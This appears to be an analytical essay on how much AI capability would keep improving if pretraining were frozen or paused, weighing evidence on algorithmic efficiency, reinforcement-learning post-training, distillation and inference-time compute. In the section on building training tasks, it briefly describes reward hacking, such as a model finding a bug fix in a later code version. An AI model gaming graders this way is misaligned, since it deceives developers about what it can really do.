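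Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. The figures of 16 and 60 therefore measure how quickly the resources needed for an existing capability fall, which affects how widely it spreads. They are a poor guide to how quickly the best models would improve with frozen compute.

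### The arithmetic of a freeze

When we take logarithms, the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to that of effective compute. If compute stops growing, the part of the growth rate that survives is

ln(efficiency gain) / [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency gain)]

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 5 a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, the share of progress that would continue without growth in pretraining is 1.10 / (1.61 + 1.10), or about 41 per cent, using the natural logarithms of the growth factors. If efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, the share is 1.79 / (1.61 + 1.79), or about 53 per cent.

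| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate left after a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Statistical model of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks and Llama families | 6 times | 53% |
| Epoch AI | Author's best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 59% |
| Scher | Catch-up by later models; not a measure of the frontier | 16 to 60 times | 63–72% |

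In the first case, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, and a gain that now takes one year would take about two and a half. In the second, it would take just under two years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons grow in proportion to the same sum, so they would slow by the same factor. Ho and colleagues put the recent doubling time at around five months, which a freeze would lengthen to about 12 months in the first case and nine or ten in the second.

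Ho and colleagues also estimate the effect directly. On their scale, frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year, and with fixed training compute they would gain about 0.3, or 54 per cent as much. This checks the arithmetic but doesn't independently support it, because the estimate of 6 comes from the same data. Their range for the gain under fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18 to 91 per cent of the 0.55.

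The result also depends on how fast training compute was growing. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is for the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.60 for GPT-4. By their central estimate, tripling training compute adds only about 0.18, so at least four-fifths of the improvement came from something other than a bigger final training run.

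That period is the nearest thing we have to a trial of frozen pretraining, and it suggests that the arithmetic may overstate how much progress a freeze would stop. But it was not a clean trial, because spending on experiments kept rising and o3 used far more inference compute than GPT-4, reasoning at length before it answered. Larger models may also have helped. According to Epoch AI's article, there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5's outputs.

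### Do better methods need bigger runs?

The arithmetic assumes that efficiency would improve just as fast if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues reject this because, in their model, better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Gundlach and colleagues challenge it differently, asking whether existing methods would have helped as much in smaller runs.

They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's 2024 paper had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model, one or more at a time. Most of these components cut the required compute by less than half, and the combined gain over older designs was only 7.9-fold. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed under 100-fold.

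They then compared increasingly large versions of the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all of today's large models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. They projected that it would reach 352-fold at the largest compute budgets of 2023. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

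A single discovery of this kind can look like a steady stream of discoveries. Each time developers enlarged their training runs, the Transformer's advantage over the old design grew, so anyone using the old design as the baseline measured more algorithmic progress. If runs stopped growing, the gain from this one change would stop growing too.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much difference this makes. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, it compares the historical path, on which efficiency doubled about every seven months, with one on which compute stays at 10^18 operations and efficiency doubles about every 13 months. With the slower doubling time, the formula implies that a freeze leaves 28 per cent of the growth rate. This may be an overestimate, since most of the remaining gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers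 cannot make again.

A freeze might also make new methods harder to find. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Ideas that look modest at small scale can also become important at large scale, and a developer barred from running large tests would never learn which ones. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied.

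There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the trend to 2023 compute budgets means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. They left out post-training and ran no experiments on data, which was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment and may depend on scale differently. Epoch AI points out that models kept improving over a recent year in which training compute barely grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by old algorithms producing larger gains at larger scale. The Gundlach results make a figure below 40 per cent plausible for pretraining alone, but they provide little evidence about AI progress as a whole.

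### What only a new base model can supply

The calculation describes a freeze, in which developers keep training new base models of the same size. A complete stop would lose more progress. Better text filters and network designs mostly reach users through a new pretraining run, so they would accumulate unused. A six-week delay like Anthropic's postpones these gains only briefly, but a stop of a year or more would leave developers improving base models whose design and knowledge were increasingly out of date. They could teach such a model some new facts in post-training or let it search the web, but they could not easily give it many more parameters or the broad grasp of a subject that comes from reading a great deal about it.

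There is also a case that pretraining limits everything built on top of it. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when the model never solves a problem. Forethought cites several studies in which small models trained this way levelled off far below larger ones. Epoch AI suggests that the methods behind today's reasoning models would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of them in 2019.

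Distillation has a similar limit. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute, but it depended on a teacher that had already been trained. If no developer trains a larger model, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but cannot by itself improve the best models much.

This argument persuades me that a limit exists, but much less that we are near it. Forethought admits that the evidence on reinforcement learning is only suggestive, and Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with much of the progress of the past two years. GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so the size of the base model was evidently not what held OpenAI back in 2025. OpenAI then went back to a larger run for Astra, perhaps because it was gaining less from post-training a smaller model, or because it had more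 chips by then.

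## How far can post-training take a model whose pretraining is finished?

A developer that stopped pretraining could still improve its newest base model a good deal, mostly through reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Each further gain takes more compute, and the size of the gains depends partly on the base model. But the few cases developers have documented suggest that one base model can yield several improved versions.

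### From a score to a change in the weights

Each time the model that practises on programs with planted bugs attempts a repair, an automatic grader runs the tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. For work that tests can't score, such as a business report, the grader may be another language model that marks the work against a list of criteria.

A single score is hard to learn from, because a pass may come from a good method or just an easy bug. The training software therefore has the model try the same task many times and compares the attempts. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the comparison starts with a subtraction:

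advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of its group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task and four pass. The average score is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in passing attempts slightly more likely and those in failing attempts slightly less likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch of tasks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) mostly used batches of 48 maths problems with 16 attempts at each. Their longest run used larger batches and made 7,400 updates.

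If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can do some of the time. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and several said the model should succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts. Once it succeeds in about 70 per cent, a developer might replace the task with harder ones. So as the model improves, the developer has to keep making harder tasks, even if the base model never changes.

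### Making the tasks

A training environment might be a working copy of the Airbnb website. Engineers build the copy and decide what the model can do in it, such as clicking and typing. Other people write the tasks and a grader for each. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. A second person may then solve a task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

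The builders also have to look for ways a model could cheat. A model told to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the same code. Developers call this "reward hacking", and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named it as a top concern. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including cheating, and builders usually have to revise a grader many times before it resists cheating.

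A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copied application may support hundreds of tasks, and each task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 each time a training run uses the task, or $2,400 for five uses. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers buy expensive ones, and its figure of 500,000 tokens is a projection for the near future. Developers still spend far more on compute than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about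 $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

Quality control is harder to obtain. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not very hard, but that managing them and controlling quality was. Another said that the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality limited the company's revenue. A pause on pretraining would free chips for reinforcement learning without adding people who can check the quality of tasks, though some pretraining staff could presumably learn to.

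AI systems can help create environments. The workshop participant used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand. AI systems are most useful where a computer can check the result. *Composition-RL* (2026) combines existing maths problems into harder ones whose answers are still easy to verify, turning a set of 12,000 problems into one of 199,000. After a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had trained on the originals, further training on pairs of combined problems raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, by 9.7 points. Combinations of three brought more gains. Simulated websites are harder to generate. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" has an AI write a copy that is too buggy to use for training.

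### What more computing buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute C. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, tripling the compute from C_mid raises the gain from half of what is possible to three-quarters, and tripling it again raises the gain to nine-tenths.

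Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with eight billion parameters, then trained for another 50,000. The later scores closely followed the curve's forecast. The experiment was large by academic standards, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the whole run in an hour.

The ceiling applies only to a particular model, training method and set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and they also raised it by letting the model write longer answers. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that cannot pretrain a larger model can still raise the ceiling in the other two ways.

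It is hard to tell from an unfinished run how close the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two training runs almost perfectly. When the runs were extended to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a model training only on maths kept following the simpler rule, while one training on maths and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

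Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports steady gains of the simpler kind for a commercial model, including on tasks that were not in its training data. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can be extended further, but Meta plots the gains against training steps and gives no compute figures. Meta may also have stopped training before the gains began to slow.

In 2025, reinforcement learning used less compute than pretraining but was expected to catch up. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 operations, worth around $1 million, on reinforcement learning for its R1 model. That was about 20 per cent of the cost of pretraining the base model. Khatri and colleagues give only 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, a closely related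 model, based on chip-hours. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total, at least about 170 times the R1 figure. If reinforcement learning compute had grown tenfold every four months, it would have risen from the R1 figure to that level in about nine months.

Epoch AI expected this growth to slow within a year or so to that of total training compute, which was then about fourfold a year. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the consultancy SemiAnalysis still described the laboratories as intent on scaling up reinforcement learning. Developers publish too little for outsiders to know whether it now uses as much compute as pretraining. If reinforcement learning already takes half of a developer's final training compute, a pretraining pause would let the developer double that amount once by moving over the compute used for pretraining. Under the simpler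 rule, a doubling gives about 30 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the developer bought chips or took them from other work.

### A low yield of information

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic about how much compute further gains will take. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he compares how much a model can learn from each token at different stages of training. He estimates that for most of pretraining it gains about three bits of information per token, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. As a rough check, GPT-4's trillion or so parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and it trained on about 10^13 tokens, which also comes to three bits per token.

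In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For the 500,000-token attempts in Mechanize's projection, it is 1.5 million times less.

This explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but it does not by itself show that returns will fall quickly. If each unit of compute taught the model 30,000 times less throughout training, a tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same improvement as before. Returns worsen only if the amount learned per unit of compute keeps falling, which happens when attempts get longer. Bits also differ in value. A bit from a test result can be more useful for learning to repair software than a bit from pretraining, because much of what a model learns in pretraining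 is unrelated to that task.

Ord is more pessimistic, guessing from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times more pretraining compute. Epoch AI replies that the data behind such estimates are thin and that methods have probably become much more efficient since those two models. I think Epoch is right about the million-fold figure, which is based on a few points read off published charts. Ord's broader warning about how much compute reinforcement learning needs is harder to dismiss, because developers are moving towards long tasks, where each score takes more compute to obtain.

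### How much depends on the base model?

Finished base models differ in how much they gain from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where a computer can check every move and small models can play. They pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a point only if it found every move of the solution.

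The models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 with a lot. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on mathematical text for different lengths of time.

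If this holds for frontier models, a developer could continue reinforcement learning during a pretraining pause but could not move to a base model that learns faster from it. However, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. That suggests that pretraining is the more serious constraint early on, and that a developer with a good base model has plenty to gain from further post-training. These experiments used far less compute than a frontier run, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over exactly.

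### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it can already do, the gains must eventually stop. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

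pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only once in 200 tries on average has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries, so pass@k at large k is a way to look for abilities that a model rarely shows.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when given one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve.

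One response was that the training had been too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, a project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours. Its developers reported that the model found solution strategies the base model lacked.

Results from 2026 show both outcomes. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and gave it up to 1,024 tries at each test problem. Training improved its results on most maths tests with one try but worsened them with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one try and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

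Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can raise a model's score over many tries without teaching it a new strategy, just by making rare but valid strategies more common. When they sorted the models' solutions by method, they found that the trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a method is new, because one that the base model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44 per cent of cases.

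Shen and colleagues could look more closely because they could calculate the probability of every legal chess move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Those correct moves already had some probability before the training, so this is a large gain in reliability but not clearly a new ability.

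Developers of commercial models report less of a trade-off. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its programming model's average score and its best score over several tries both rose throughout training. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved at its training tasks with both one try and 16. But the companies chose which results to publish, and 16 tries is a much easier test than 1,024.

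On balance, reinforcement learning seems to work mainly by making rare successes common, but that is enough to produce large gains in what a system can do. If errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Training that raises the rate per step to 99 per cent would raise the completion rate to about 37 per cent, which for users amounts to a new ability. Post-training can therefore help most on long tasks, because they have many steps to make reliable.

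### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can add methods that the base model lacks, because the training examples come from another, usually stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that it could expand a model's reasoning where reinforcement learning did not. Distillation also takes very little compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, then gave it a short period of reinforcement learning with about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this second stage took less than 0.01 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which is built on a Meta model, on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 before applying reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took under 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, and the model's scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1.

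A model trained on another model's solutions can lose other abilities. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model got worse at many other subjects and better at a few. Google's Gemma got worse at everything they tested outside maths. Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, but less.

Distillation during a pretraining pause would mostly help developers whose models are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to distill from. The leader can still train a model on that model's own best solutions. Barber and Denain found that developers already reuse successful attempts from their environments in this way.

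In 2023 Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training enhancements they surveyed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Before reasoning models, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. If the 20 per cent estimate for R1 is right, the figure for reinforcement learning was far higher by early 2025.

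Epoch AI later applied the same approach to o1 and its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, and concluded that o1's much better results in maths and science came from its reasoning training, not from a lot more training compute. In the earlier GPT-5 illustration, new post-training methods let $22 million of training match $202 million, a gain of about ninefold. That is in the same range as the older estimates, but it is not a measurement. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which a comparison of training costs leaves out.

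### How many versions can one base model support?

DeepSeek's V3 is a well-documented example. DeepSeek produced at least three models from one pretrained base: V3 itself, R1-Zero and R1. R1's scores were very similar to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a single round of further training moved DeepSeek from an ordinary chatbot to o1's level.

Companies can also continue training a model that someone else pretrained. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it did not have to pretrain a model from scratch. Cursor reports that Composer 2's results on public programming tests are comparable to those of the best systems.

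Other companies appear to follow the same practice, judging by their version numbers. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and had reached version 1.2 by August. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used more varied environments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Neither source shows that the base model stayed the same, but companies would have little time to pretrain a new flagship model between such releases.

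These cases do not establish how far post-training can go, but they suggest that a developer could still produce two or three more versions of a leading model during a pause of about six months on pretraining alone, with most of the improvement in programming and other work that a computer can score. Stopping reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026, would interrupt more of this improvement than delaying the next base model would.

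What developers could still do during a pretraining pause would also depend on what counted as pretraining. Before applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, Cursor trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, using next-token prediction, as in the original run. Cursor tested this "continued pretraining" at three scales on a smaller Qwen model and found that the versions that predicted code better also scored higher after reinforcement learning. If a pause stopped only new base models, developers could still use continued pretraining to improve existing ones and increase how much they gain from later post-training.

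## Can more computing at answer time stand in for a larger model?

More computing at answer time can only partly stand in for a larger model. On many reasoning tasks, a model can match one that took ten times as much compute to train if it uses roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on each answer. This works best where a computer can check the answers, and it fails on problems far beyond the model's ability. Developers also have too few chips to offer that much inference compute to every customer.

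### Longer reasoning, more attempts and search

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model work longer on one attempt. When the attempt grows too long for the model to read at once, software can replace the earlier part with a summary so the model can continue.

A developer can also run many separate attempts and pick one answer, either by choosing the most common one or by using a checker, such as a set of tests or a second model, to score each answer and choose the best. Search scores unfinished solutions, so the system can abandon a bad start and use its tokens on a promising one.

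*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on school competition maths, using Google's PaLM 2. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easier problems, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many separate attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

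The methods also differ in speed. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 32 billion parameters on maths problems. A single long chain of thought used tokens more efficiently, but running attempts in parallel and voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

Newer models seem to get more out of one long attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares one long attempt with ten short attempts that share the same token budget. The ten attempts count as a success if any of them is right. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the three newest models did worse with ten short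 attempts than with one long one, though the sample had only twelve problems.

### Why a checker matters

Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten. In 22 independent tries, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent. But on average about two of the 22 answers will be right, so a user who picks one at random will still be right only 10 per cent of the time.

A vote among a model's answers helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake three times in ten and gives the right answer less often than that, extra tries make the vote more likely to pick the mistake.

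An unreliable checker limits the success rate that repeated tries can reach. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its answers right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Each try then has a 10 per cent chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 4.5 per cent chance of producing an accepted wrong one. The first accepted answer will be right about 69 per cent of the time, however many tries are allowed. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found such a plateau in results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, when it could submit only ten of its answers. When every answer could be tested, success kept rising with the number of tries.

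The tries may not be independent either. A 10 per cent success rate over a set of tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case 22 tries would solve no more tasks than one try would.

McFadyen and colleagues measured what a perfect checker adds by telling models whether each answer was right and letting them try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback made less difference on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 points with it and 13 without, perhaps because the models could already run code to check their own work. Users with hard questions rarely have an answer key, so the 25-point gain would be difficult to reproduce outside a test.

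Even the 9 points are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any right answer during a run, including one the model later replaced. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. On HealthBench, which uses medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small pilot suggested that a language model acting as judge could recover much of the loss on some tests.

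### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson made some of the first estimates of how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. More training compute can be replaced when the reasoning divides into steps, and much more when answers are easy to check. They had little confidence in that last estimate, which extrapolates well beyond the AlphaCode data. In a similar set of maths results, extra tries eventually stopped helping.

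Snell and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better spent on a larger model or on longer answers from a small one. If a model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same text, both its training and each token it writes take M times the compute. The small model can use the same total by multiplying its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / tokens generated in use)

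The experiment compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. If the models generate only 0.16 times as many tokens in use as they were trained on, the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer for the same total compute. If they generate 22 times as many, it can use only about 16 times as much. With light use, the small model usually did better on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little and the larger model did better. The larger model gave only one direct answer to each problem, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done with extra inference compute.

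Modern reasoning models seem to trade training compute for answer-time compute at a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14. The increase in answer-time compute may be smaller than the increase in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

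| Source | Type of task | Training compute replaced | Extra inference per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Reasoning in steps | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Code and formal proofs with a cheap checker | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Graduate-level science questions | 10 times | 14 to 25 times as many tokens |

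These rates give a rough estimate of how much extra inference could make up for a pretraining freeze. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year. If it takes 14 to 25 times as much inference to match a tenfold increase in training, a developer would have to use six to ten times as much computing on each answer to make up for one missing year of growth, and 40 to 90 times as much for two.

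More computing at answer time can replace only a limited amount of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a combination of techniques could usually substitute for a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute. They were writing about models such as GPT-4, which answered without long reasoning, and today's models have already made some of those gains. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period studied, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

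A larger model can also make better use of extra tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, according to Ruiloba Portilla. But on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, so inference is least able to replace training on the hard tasks that frontier developers most want their models to do better.

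### What larger token budgets buy

Hacking tests provide some of the strongest evidence that more inference helps, because a system either captures the target or does not. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 60 per cent would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

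A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gain as a time horizon. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from using 20 times as many tokens would otherwise have taken about 13 months of progress. A developer that already uses large token budgets cannot get the same gain again.

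Other tasks respond less. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budgets that evaluators typically use with still larger ones.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
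| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect their high starting budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But HealthBench scores barely improved even from a very low starting budget. When models received no feedback, at least 92 per cent of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro stopped before the tokens ran out because the model kept repeating an answer.

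More thinking can reduce the total cost of a task. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, runs the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, and the newest version consists of small games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model scored 62.7 per cent at the highest level, and the whole test cost $26,098. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2 per cent and the test cost $49,791. The model probably wasted far fewer moves when it thought carefully before each one.

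Across the ARC-AGI tests, though, scores usually level off as models think for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Specialised systems can also do fairly well on small budgets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a task.

### Does the cost persist?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly lets models make good use of longer answers, so each improvement adds to the inference cost every time someone uses the model. By contrast, a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

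Epoch AI accepts much of this but expects the cost of any given capability to fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs fall five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after.

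Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year for running a well-known set of tests, but weighted averages of the same data range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on whether they include one group of results. These figures vary too much to support a forecast. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on a larger model's answers may do better on tests than in real work.

A pause on training would probably slow the fall in costs. Part of that fall comes from better chips and more efficient software for running models, and those improvements could continue. But developers also cut costs by training smaller models to match larger ones and by training models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI's reply to Ord is therefore stronger if a pause stops only pretraining growth than if it also stops post-training.

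It is also easy to overestimate how much recent progress came from spending more on inference, because longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. AISI found that an AI agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a person ten times as long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts only a rise in cost relative to human labour as inference scaling.

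By that definition, Redwood Research found that successive frontier models had not become more expensive at the limit of their time horizons. The horizons still doubled about every three months when the cost per task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Ord, by contrast, had seen moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If Redwood is right, most of this progress would continue even if inference spending were held at its present share of human cost, and spending more would add to it.

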